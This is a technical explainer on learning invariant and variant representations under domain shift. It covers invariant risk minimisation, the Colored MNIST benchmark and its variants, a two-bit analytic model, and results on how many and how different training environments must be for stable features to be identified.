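# Learning invariant and variant representations to separate stable from spurious features under domain shift

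## Background: stable features, spurious features and environments

Invariant and variant representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for data from several sources. Each method trains an encoder, the part of a model that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers called a representation. The vector has an invariant part, which should hold features whose link to the label stays the same across sources, and a variant part, which should hold whatever changes. The aim is a model that still works on data from a hospital, camera or country that contributed nothing to its training.

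### Why pooled training learns the background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with the task of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can therefore reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

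Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran pictures of cows in different settings through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included water and beach and no animal. They then measured the effect with camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest. A classifier trained on ten locations had an error of 19.06% on new pictures from those locations and 41.04% on pictures from nine new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at the old ones. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new locations, so it probably does not explain the gap. Researchers still use these data to test transfer between regions, for instance in *WildIng* (2026).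 Domain shift is the general name for such a difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on.

The training objective causes this failure. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, pools all the data and minimises the average loss. Any feature that lowers this average gains weight, whether or not it will predict the label elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues add that a spurious cue, such as a large green texture, is often simpler to detect than the real object.

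Pooling the data also discards evidence that the background is an unreliable feature. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Comparing the two collections shows that the link between cows and grass varies, but mixing them in equal numbers shows only that 85% of cows stand on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the training data in separate environments, or domains, each of which is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs and labels.

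A stable feature is a property of the input that has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. A cow's shape, for example, should be a stable feature. A spurious feature also predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments.

### A worked example

A system of three variables makes the distinction exact. In Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes the label Y, and Y causes X₂:

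- X₁ = Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero. The two training environments differ only in σ², which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The task is to predict Y by least squares.

Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1, because Y is X₁ plus noise. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives the covariance of X₂ and Y, 2σ², divided by the variance of X₂, 2σ² + 1. The coefficients for the regression on both follow from the difference X₂ − X₁, which is the noise in Y plus the noise in X₂. The best estimate of the noise in Y is σ²/(σ² + 1) times this difference, and adding that estimate to X₁ gives the two coefficients in the table. The last column is a possible new environment.

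| Regression of Y | Coefficient | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From X₂ | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.167 |
| From both, weight on X₁ | 1/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.909 |
| From both, weight on X₂ | σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.091 |

Only the regression from X₁ keeps the same coefficient across environments, but ERM relies almost entirely on X₂. With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, the pooled regression puts a weight of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. Its mean squared error is 0.92 where σ² is 10 and 0.96 where σ² is 20. The stable rule, which uses X₁ alone, has errors of 10 and 20, more than ten times as large. In the environment with σ² = 0.1, the pooled rule has the larger error, at 0.88 compared with 0.1 for the stable rule.

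Arjovsky and colleagues also allow environments that replace the equation for X₂. If X₂ is set to the constant 10⁶, for example, the pooled rule's prediction is off by roughly 940,000. Across all the environments they allow, only the rule that gives X₁ a weight of 1 and ignores X₂ has a finite worst-case error.

### Three conditions that share the name "invariance"

The literature uses "invariant" for conditions that can contradict one another. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, sort the methods by the condition they impose, and observe that none of them consistently beats ERM on real benchmarks. Write Φ(X) for the representation of an input X. The main conditions are these:

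- Φ(X) has the same distribution in every environment. This allows the relation between representation and label to change, and forbids any feature that is more common in one environment than in another, even a stable one.
- Φ(X) has the same distribution in every environment once the label is fixed. This allows the share of each label to change, and forbids any change in the features of the examples that carry a given label.
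- The label has the same distribution, or in a weaker version the same mean, given Φ(X). This allows any kind of input to become rarer or more common, and forbids any change in what a value of the representation implies about the label.

Example 1 shows how much the conditions differ. The table shows how each condition applies to the two training environments when the representation is X₁ alone or X₂ alone.

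| Condition | X₁ meets it | X₂ meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of the feature | no | no |
| Same distribution of the feature given Y | no | yes |
| Same mean of Y given the feature | yes | no |
| Same distribution of Y given the feature | no | no |

X₂ is Y plus noise of a fixed size, so its distribution given Y is the same in every environment. The distribution of X₁ given Y has variance σ²/2, which changes between environments. In this example, a method that matched distributions within each label would therefore keep the spurious feature, X₂, and drop the stable one, X₁.

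Matching the whole distribution of the representation has a simpler flaw. Arjovsky and colleagues take a case where half the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in another. A classifier on a matched representation must predict "positive" equally often in both. If it does so half the time, as perfect accuracy in the balanced environment requires, it can be right on at most 60% of the other. (They put the ceiling at 20%, which does not follow from their figures.)

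Their own definition uses the mean of the label given the representation. A representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if one classifier on top of Φ is optimal in all of them at once. For squared error and cross-entropy the optimal classifier is a conditional mean, so the definition amounts to

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for a representation with this property that also predicts well.

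In Example 1, X₁ would fail if invariance required equal distributions rather than equal means, because the noise in Y grows with σ². Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that equality of means is strictly weaker than equality of distributions. The representation must also predict well, because one that maps every input to the same constant can count as invariant. According to Patel, a constant representation meets the stricter condition of equal distributions exactly when the label has the same distribution in every environment.

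The appropriate condition depends on how the data arise. Wang and Veitch discuss a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic damage at 11 clinics in Thailand, where room lighting, worn cameras and uneven use of eye drops altered the pictures. Disease causes the damage that a photograph shows, so the appearance of damage given the diagnosis should stay fixed while the share of sick patients may differ, and matching given the label is appropriate. When the inputs include both causes and effects of the label, as a large set of medical tests does, the condition on the label given the representation fits instead. Matching the whole distribution suits a case such as product reviews, where the mood of a product's audience influences both the style of a review and whether readers judge it helpful. Wang and Veitch warn that the wrong condition can make a model depend more on spurious factors.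 Digit shape in Colored MNIST, the standard test with coloured digits, satisfies all three conditions, so success on that test does not distinguish between them.

### Stable in which environments?

A feature is stable only relative to a stated set of environments. Suppose that in Example 1 the noise in Y always has variance 10, the equation for X₂ never changes, and the environments differ only in the spread of X₁. The regression on both variables then has coefficients 1/11 and 10/11 in every environment. X₂ is still an effect of Y, but together with X₁ it gives a stable prediction, with an error of 0.91 compared with 10 for X₁ alone. Adding an environment that changes the equation for X₂ makes X₂ spurious again.

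Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call the best stable set of variables the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes of the label, the direct effects that the environments do not disturb, and the other direct causes of those effects. It includes every variable that adds to the prediction if the environments intervene on nothing, and only the direct causes if they intervene on everything except the label.

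Stable and causal features often coincide because the distribution of the label given all its direct causes cannot change as long as no environment alters the mechanism that produces the label. But a stable feature need not be a cause. Patel proves that even when the environments are varied enough to expose every effect of the label and every missing cause, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes and none of the label's direct or indirect effects. An invariant set can therefore include irrelevant variables, and the direct causes are the smallest such set.

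Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, found stable but apparently non-causal features in a physical light tunnel with sensors at three positions. They derived a binary label from an infrared reading at the first position and let an adversary tamper with the sensors at the third. A procedure for finding stable and predictive variables in three training environments selected the lamp's colour settings and both readings from the second position. Those readings probably do not cause the label, and the researchers suspect a hidden common influence such as background light. The resulting predictor still tied for the lowest error under all but the mildest tampering, and it did better than a predictor using the lamp settings alone.

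### From selecting variables to learning them

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) traces the link between causes and invariance back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this link into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. The analyst lists candidate variables and tests whether the label relates to each subset of them in the same way in every environment. The procedure returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With high probability, this set contains only direct causes of the label, though it may be empty.

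In one of their cases, from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies clearly more in the data with interventions than in the data without. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passes the invariance test. Such tests are easy to get wrong, however. Patel tried two natural designs that should wrongly reject an invariant set 5% of the time, but they did so 49% and 100% of the time.

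Invariant causal prediction also needs meaningful input variables, and the number of subsets to consider doubles with each added variable. An image has many pixels, and no single pixel determines whether it shows a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore applied the invariance requirement to a representation that an encoder learns, rather than to a subset of the given variables.

### Why keep a variant part

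Keeping only the invariant part of a representation can lose useful information, because a spurious feature may be very informative within a single environment. In Example 1 with σ² = 10, using X₂ cuts the error from 10 to 0.91, given enough labelled data from that environment to refit the coefficients. This improvement is impossible if the encoder has discarded X₂. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for robots in *SplitJEPA*. A robot that pushes a cube should act the same way when the camera shifts or the lights dim, but other computations may need that variation. They define the split without labels, with invariant factors being those that paired observations share and variant factors being those that may differ within a pair.

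The variant part is also needed for reconstruction. The autoencoder in *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) has one encoder for the invariant part, shared by all environments, a separate encoder per environment for the variant part, and a single decoder that rebuilds the input. The decoder receives no explicit information about the environment, so anything specific to it must come from the variant part. Users can then sample the variant part from a chosen environment's distribution to generate inputs that resemble those from that environment.

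A variant part also lets researchers inspect what the encoder removed from the invariant part. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) trains a decoder after fixing the encoder, then uses it to produce pictures of coloured digits from representations whose blocks have been exchanged. In the examples shown, exchanging one block changes the digit and exchanging the other changes the colour. If colour information had leaked into the digit's block, exchanging that block would have changed the colour in the pictures too.

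## Setting up the coloured-digit test

In Colored MNIST, a researcher knows in advance which feature is stable, which is spurious and what score a model can get from each. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It is still widely used, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) lists it among the standard tasks of DomainBed, a benchmark suite for models that must work in unseen environments.

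### The recipe

Divide the images into two training environments and one test environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), for example, puts 30,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment. Then treat each image as follows:

1. Give it a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
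3. Copy the final label as a colour code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Because of the flip in step 2, a model that recognised every digit would predict the final label correctly in only 75% of images in each environment. Without the flip, shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM could reach zero error without using colour.

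The flips in step 3 make colour a better predictor of the label than shape during training. Colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, which gives 85% of the pooled images, ten points more than shape. The difference between the two flip rates, 0.1 and 0.2, is the only evidence in the training data that colour is unreliable. If both rates were 0.15, the pooled data would look the same, but colour would be stable across the training environments and no method could learn from the training data to ignore it.

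The test value of 0.9 reverses the link between colour and label, so a model that predicts from colour is wrong nine times out of ten. With a value of 0.5, the same model would score 50%, which would look like guessing.

The order of the steps matters too. If step 3 copied the preliminary label instead of the final one, colour would match the final label in only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of images in the first training environment, and it would add nothing for a model that already recognised the digit. Because colour follows the final label, it also carries information about which labels step 2 flipped, which shape does not. Descriptions of the test sometimes confuse the two labels. According to *Fishr* (2021), green digits in the first environment have a 90% chance of belonging to one digit class, but that is the probability for the noisy label, and the probability for the digit itself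 is 70%.

### Reference scores and the original result

The recipe determines the scores of the simplest predictors. The table lists these scores alongside the results that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, which are means over ten runs.

| Predictor | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Digit shape only, best possible | 75 | 75 |
| Colour only | 85 | 10 |
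| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

ERM behaves almost like the colour-only rule. No rule based on digit class and colour can be expected to exceed 85% accuracy in training, so ERM's 87.4% means that the network also memorised some individual flipped labels. ERM scores a little above 10% in testing because it does not follow colour in every image.

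Suppose a model recognises every digit and, when shape and colour point to different labels, follows shape on a share q of the images. Its expected accuracy is 85 − 10q percent in training and 10 + 65q percent at test. Switching entirely from colour to shape therefore lowers training accuracy by only 10 points and raises test accuracy by 65. ERM fits only the training data, so it avoids the 10-point loss and is unaffected by the gain at test. Its test score corresponds to a q of about 0.11.

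The gap between IRM's training and test scores shows its dependence on colour better than either score alone. A model that ignores colour should score the same in both, and the greyscale model nearly does, with a gap of 0.5 points. The gap is 3.9 points for IRM and 70.3 for ERM, so IRM removed most of the dependence on colour, but not all of it. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output in each environment. The curves for IRM were closer together than those for ERM but separated at extreme outputs, where there were few images. The researchers suspect that having so few images made the differences there hard to estimate and therefore hard to penalise.

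The original experiment used a small network with three layers and 390 hidden units. *Fishr* lists the other settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials. Training ran for 501 passes through the data in batches of half the training set, with a weight of about 91,000 on the invariance penalty after a warm-up of 190 steps. Other groups have obtained lower scores for IRM than the original 66.9%, which is better treated as a good result than as a typical one. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, measured 59.2% in the worst environment and quote 59.3% from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Their ERM score, 17.2%, matches the original. Differences in tuning may explain part of the gap in IRM scores, since results on this test depend on whether researchers use the test environment to choose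 settings.

### The two-bit model

A network's score depends on both what the training objective rewards and how well the network recognises digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) isolates the objective by replacing each image with two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit X₁ equals −Y with probability α and Y otherwise. The colour bit X₂ equals −Y with probability β and Y otherwise. An environment is a pair (α, β), so Colored MNIST has the training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) and the test environment (0.25, 0.9).

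With the squared loss ½(f − Y)², the best prediction for any input is the mean of Y given that input. ERM pools the two training environments, which gives β an average value of 0.15. When both bits are +1, the weight of evidence for Y = +1 is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and for Y = −1 it is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The mean of Y is the difference divided by the sum:

(0.6375 − 0.0375) / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.8889

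When shape is +1 and colour is −1, the weights are 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 and 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and the prediction is

(0.1125 − 0.2125) / (0.1125 + 0.2125) = −0.3077

The other two inputs give the same values with opposite signs. Colour always determines the sign of the prediction, and shape only changes its magnitude.

Pooling the training environments hides a difference between them. For shape +1 and colour −1, the best prediction is −0.5 in the environment with β = 0.1 and −0.143 in the one with β = 0.2, so no single classifier that uses both bits in full can be optimal in both. A classifier that uses only shape can be optimal in both, because the mean of Y given X₁ = +1 is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for every value of β. Kamath and colleagues show that the only two predictors invariant across all values of β between 0 and 1 are this shape rule, which predicts +0.5 or −0.5, and one that always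 predicts 0. IRM selects the shape rule because its loss is lower.

| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Shape rule | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the colour link reverses, ERM does much worse than a predictor that ignores the input. The shape rule can outperform ERM even without a full reversal, because ERM's loss rises linearly with β and passes 0.375 at a β of about 0.30. If colour in the new environment still matched the label in more than 70% of cases, ERM would be better by this measure.

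IRMv1 penalises violations of a condition weaker than full invariance, but in this standard case that condition also selects the shape rule. But Kamath and colleagues found that with α = 0.1 and training β values of 0.2 and 0.25, the same condition selects a predictor that extrapolates worse than ERM.

### What the standard design makes easy

Colored MNIST has several convenient properties that real data may lack. Researchers have built variants that remove them, usually one or two at a time.

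In the standard coloured-digit test, shape is always the stable feature, so a method could do well because its network happens to favour shape, not because it has compared the environments. To check for this, the roles can be swapped so that colour is stable and shape is spurious. In the two-bit model, this swap changes only the features' names, so a method that relies on the environments should pass both versions. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a further version in which colour directly affects the label, by an amount that varies between environments. Discarding colour then loses useful information, so this version is relevant to methods that keep a variant representation.

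In every environment, half the images carry each label and the mix of digits is the same. This balance helps digit shape meet all three invariance conditions at once. Each colour also makes up half of every environment, so you cannot tell from colour alone which environment an image comes from.

In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built Colored MNIST Plus (CMNIST+), which keeps the 25% label noise of Colored MNIST but uses three colours and unequal labels. A parameter ρ sets the strength of the spurious links, and the two remaining colours share the rest equally in the training environments.

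| Environment | Share of label 1 | Colour of images with label 1 | Colour of images with label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | green with probability ρ | red with probability ρ |
| Training 2 | 10% | blue with probability ρ | red with probability ρ |
| Test | 50% | 80% red, 10% green, 10% blue | 20% red, 40% green, 40% blue |

Colour now helps to identify the environment, and the environment predicts the label. This creates a loophole in IRM, whose condition compares the label's mean only at values of the representation that occur in both environments. If the representation encodes the environment, no value occurs in both, so the condition holds trivially. A model that guesses the environment from colour, and the label from the environment, would be 88% accurate in training at ρ = 0.9 and 35% accurate at test.

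Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and selected models using only the training environments. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The matching penalty in the table pushes the representation towards having the same distribution across environments within each label.

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
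| Matching penalty alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with matching penalty | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

At ρ = 0.8, a rule based on colour alone is right in 85% of training images, as in the original test, so a stronger link between colour and label cannot alone explain the drop in IRM's accuracy. We cannot safely compare the result directly with the original 66.9%, because the network and tuning differ. However, Guo and colleagues also trained IRM on a series of mixtures of the two datasets, and its accuracy fell gradually as the mixture approached CMNIST+. Balancing the labels by oversampling did not restore IRM's accuracy. Adding the matching penalty helped considerably at the two lower values of ρ, but not at ρ = 0.9.

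The third colour makes it easier to see when a model fails because it has learned only colour. Two colours can produce equally strong links, but in the example Guo and colleagues give, the natural test environment then lies midway between the training environments, and a model that had learned only colour would score 50% there.

The label noise is the same in every environment, so shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in each, and the shape rule has the same loss in each. A method that only equalised losses across environments could therefore find the shape rule. In the regression example with X₁ and X₂, by contrast, the stable rule had an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

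In Extended Colored MNIST, Koyama and Yamaguchi added a blue channel that is either on or off, and made the label noise depend on it. Labels flip with probability 0.25 in one state and 0.75 in the other, and how often blue is on varies between environments. Shape and blue together predict the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, but the accuracy of a rule based on shape alone can drop to 25%. IRM scored 43.0% in the worst environment, compared with 59.2% on the original test, while ERM stayed near 17%. Koyama and Yamaguchi's method, which aligns the gradients of the loss across environments, scored 59.4%. Because the frequency of blue changes, a method that forces the whole representation to have the same distribution in every environment would have to discard blue, which it needs to predict the label.

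The researcher tells the algorithm which of two environments each image belongs to, and the environments differ only in how strongly colour is linked to the label. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) replaces them with 1,000 environments in which this strength changes along a straight line or a sine wave. ERM again had the worst test accuracy of the methods compared.

In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) withheld the environments and inferred them from the mistakes of two networks, each trained on half the data. They then applied GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 10.1% with the supplied environments and 69.7% with the inferred ones. The two-bit model suggests that the supplied environments work badly because, however they are weighted, colour still predicts the label with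 at least 80% accuracy and so remains a better signal than shape. The inferred grouping separates the images whose colour misleads from the rest, and giving the two groups similar weight makes colour useless as a predictor. Known environments therefore help IRM, which compares them, but do little for a method that only reweights them.

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) added rotation to study what happens as the number of environments grows. Each environment in their Rotated-Colored MNIST has a rotation angle, in steps of 45 degrees, and a colour-flip probability, in steps of 0.1. The test environment has upright digits and a flip probability of 0.5, so colour is uninformative. They raised the number of training environments from 3 to 17 while holding the total number of training images fixed.

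CORAL, which aligns the statistics of the representation across all environments, peaked at 71.96% with its weakest penalty and fell to 69.38% with 17 environments. With its strongest penalty, it fell from 67.69% to 59.78%. Nguyen and colleagues' model, which aligns only selected groups of environments, fell from a peak of 75.31% to 73.45%. The peak is slightly above the expected ceiling of 75%, which chance variation in the flipped labels could explain. These results are better evidence of how much aligning very different environments lowers accuracy than of how well a model resists a shortcut. If the training environments cover the colour settings evenly, colour matches the label in only about 55% of the pooled images, so even ERM would gain little accuracy from using it.

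The test has one spurious feature, colour, with two values, so an encoder has to discard a single bit. Most implementations store this bit in separate image channels, and anyone who knew that colour was spurious could remove it by converting the images to greyscale. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) uses five digit classes and five colours, and keeps the label correct with probability 0.75. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020), each of the ten digits has its own average colour, and individual images vary around it. Widening this variation makes the colours of different digits overlap, which gradually weakens the shortcut. Colour is random at test time.

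Such versions can also separate two kinds of failure that a red-green test does not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) uses the digits 5, 6 and 9, with two training colours each. One evaluation set shows the digits in six colours absent from training. Another reassigns the training colours to different digits, so that a 9 appears in a colour used for 6 in training. A model may fail on the new colours because it cannot process unfamiliar inputs, even if no colour is associated with a wrong digit. When the colours are reassigned, they are all familiar, and errors come from relying on colour. Colored MNIST tests only the reassigned case, since both of its colours appear in training.

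*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) replaces colour with a bright marker that never covers the digit's strokes. The encoder then has to separate the marker from the digit's shape within a single greyscale image, and converting to greyscale no longer removes the spurious feature. The label noise is still 25%, and the link between marker and label still reverses at test, so the scores keep much of their original meaning.

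## Collecting environments that differ enough

Methods that compare environments can learn only from the differences between them. In a useful set of environments, the link between the spurious feature and the label varies, while the link between the stable feature and the label stays the same. Colored MNIST is constructed to meet both conditions. With real data, someone has to decide how to divide the examples into environments, and many natural divisions fail to meet both conditions.

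To illustrate with the two-bit model, we pool the two training environments of Colored MNIST and divide the pool into two groups. The table gives the mean label, on a scale from −1 to +1, among examples whose shape bit is +1 and among those whose colour bit is +1.

| Division into two groups | Mean label given shape +1 | Mean label given colour +1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
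| By original environment | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| By colour | 0.89 and −0.31 | no value in the second group |
| By label | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| By whether colour matches the label | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 |

Randomly dividing a dataset in two produces samples from the same distribution, so colour looks as stable as shape. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers commonly shuffle data this way, which removes useful structure. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the dataset's makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

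Dividing by colour is counterproductive because it makes shape look unstable while hiding the instability of colour. Each group contains only one colour, so colour passes any test that compares values found in both groups. Dividing by label makes both features look unstable. The last division gives the clearest contrast between shape and colour, but it requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

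### Counting environments in linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues give a sufficient number of environments for a linear setting. The label is a linear function of hidden stable variables plus independent noise ε with mean zero. The input X has d dimensions and is a linear mixture of the stable variables with spurious ones, which may correlate with the noise. A linear representation of rank r keeps r independent combinations of the d inputs. If such a representation supports one optimal classifier across the training environments, as the IRM objective demands, it also does so in every other environment of the kind they allow, provided that the training environments number about d − r + d/r and lie in "linear general position". This means that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

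E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ],

one for each training environment e, span more than d − r dimensions. Roughly, each new environment has to add a constraint that the others do not already imply.

With ten input dimensions, the formula gives 19 environments for a representation of rank 1 and 7 for one of rank 5. The assumption requires more than this number and the theorem requires at least this number, so the count is uncertain by one. Representations of higher rank need fewer environments, but they can discard fewer spurious features and may fail the test in training.

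Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic, and their simulations support this. With ten stable and ten spurious input dimensions, the formula gives 12 environments for a representation of rank 10. They used three, and IRM still recovered the coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight versions of the task. The environments differed in a noise level that affected all the spurious features at once, which may be why three were enough.

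*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) objects that the formula grows with the number of input dimensions, which is huge for images even if a few hidden factors generate them. In the paper's own analysis, the number of environments needed depends only on the number of hidden spurious features. The label y is +1 or −1. Given the label, the stable features are Gaussian with mean yμ_c in every environment, and the spurious features are Gaussian with mean yμₑ, where μₑ and the variance can differ between environments. The input is a linear function of all these features, and the features can be recovered from it. Given unlimited data and barring coincidences among the parameters, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only the stable features if and only if there are more environments than spurious features.

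With too few environments, a combination of spurious features can look stable. Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means for label +1 are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature's link to the label varies, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so it passes as stable. Suppose there is also a truly stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and both labels are equally common. The stable feature alone classifies 84% of cases correctly, and adding the sum raises this to 99%, so IRM's objective favors using both. In a new environment where the spurious features have means (−1, −2), the combined rule is 7% accurate.

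A third training environment with means (2, 2) would show that the sum is not stable, because its mean there is 4. No other weighting of the two features has the same non-zero mean in all three environments, so only the stable feature would remain. Rosenfeld and colleagues think real problems seldom have enough environments for this, because they expect complex data to have many more spurious features than environments.

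When the input is a nonlinear function of the hidden features, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the stable features for inputs close to the training environments and keeps all features for other inputs. In training, it differs from the ideal representation on a tiny fraction of examples, so its invariance penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently distant environment, its predictions match those of ERM on almost every example. This proves that such a solution exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

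### When two are enough and infinitely many are not

In the two-bit model, any two environments are enough if they share the shape flip rate α and differ in the colour flip rate β. Kamath and colleagues prove that a predictor that is invariant across such a pair is invariant across every β between 0 and 1. The mean label given colour +1 is 1 − 2β, so it differs between any two environments with different β.

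However, adding more environments does not fix a condition that is too weak. In the earlier case with α = 0.1, IRMv1's condition selects a poor predictor, and it still selects the same one after any number of training environments with β below 0.28 are added.

Kamath and colleagues also consider families of environments indexed by a number θ between 0 and 1. They prove that if the distribution is only assumed to change continuously with θ, training on every environment with θ below 1/4 can fail to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. For example, with coloured digits, suppose the share of high digits rises steadily with θ, while the colour flip rate stays at 0.1 until θ reaches 1/4 and then climbs. The infinitely many environments below 1/4 all differ, but a rule that uses both shape and colour is optimal in every one.

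The guarantee holds again if the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, so that their values over any short interval determine their values everywhere. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments are then enough for the full invariance condition. For the weaker condition behind IRMv1, the proof needs a continuous range of training environments. The two-bit family is analytic, but nobody can check whether a group of hospitals or cameras belongs to such a family. It is safer to collect environments that already differ in the links that might change after deployment.

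### How much the environments must differ

With unlimited data, two environments in which colour matches the label 85% and 85.1% of the time would be enough. With real samples, the size of the difference matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure it with a separation parameter γ. For a given value x of the stable features, let μₑⱼ(x) be the mean of spurious feature j in environment e. Then

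γ² = E[ maxⱼ (maxₑ μₑⱼ(x) − minₑ μₑⱼ(x))² ],

where the outer average runs over the values of the stable features. In the two-bit model, examples with shape +1 have a mean colour of 0.4 in the environment with β = 0.1 and 0.3 in the one with β = 0.2. The gap is 0.1, and it is the same size for shape −1, so γ is 0.1.

Because γ uses the largest gap, one feature that varies a lot can hide others that do not vary at all. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. Let μₑ now be the vector of strengths with which the spurious features follow the label in environment e, and sum over all pairs of environments:

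F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ

If some combination of spurious features is linked to the label in the same way in every environment, the smallest eigenvalue of F is zero. In the example with means (2, 1) and (1, 2), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the sum of the two features. Adding the environment with means (2, 2) raises the eigenvalues to 3 and 1.

The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one. If k of the d dimensions are stable, full rank therefore requires at least d − k + 1 environments, which agrees with the count of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues prove that full rank is sufficient, apart from exact coincidences, in a linear-Gaussian model where only these strengths change. Fewer environments can suffice if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. *SplitJEPA* uses a related full-rank condition for the variant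 part. A blue channel that never changes in training is a simple example of a direction without variation.

In the same model, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E|γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and k(d − k) is the number of parameters that specify a k-dimensional subspace of d dimensions. The γ² comes from how hard it is to tell the correct subspace from a slightly wrong one: the statistical difference between the two shrinks in proportion to γ². Halving γ thus quadruples the data required. Dividing the same examples among more environments does not lower the total unless it also increases the separation. If γ is zero, no amount of data identifies the stable subspace. The formula assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a fixed multiple of γ², along with regularity conditions that Zhou and colleagues impose rather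 than derive.

### Computing the diagnostic on coloured digits

Calculating γ requires knowing which features are spurious. Zhou and colleagues propose a diagnostic that does not:

1. In each environment, compute the correlation between each feature and the label.
2. For each feature, subtract the smallest of these correlations from the largest.
3. Take the median of the resulting ranges.

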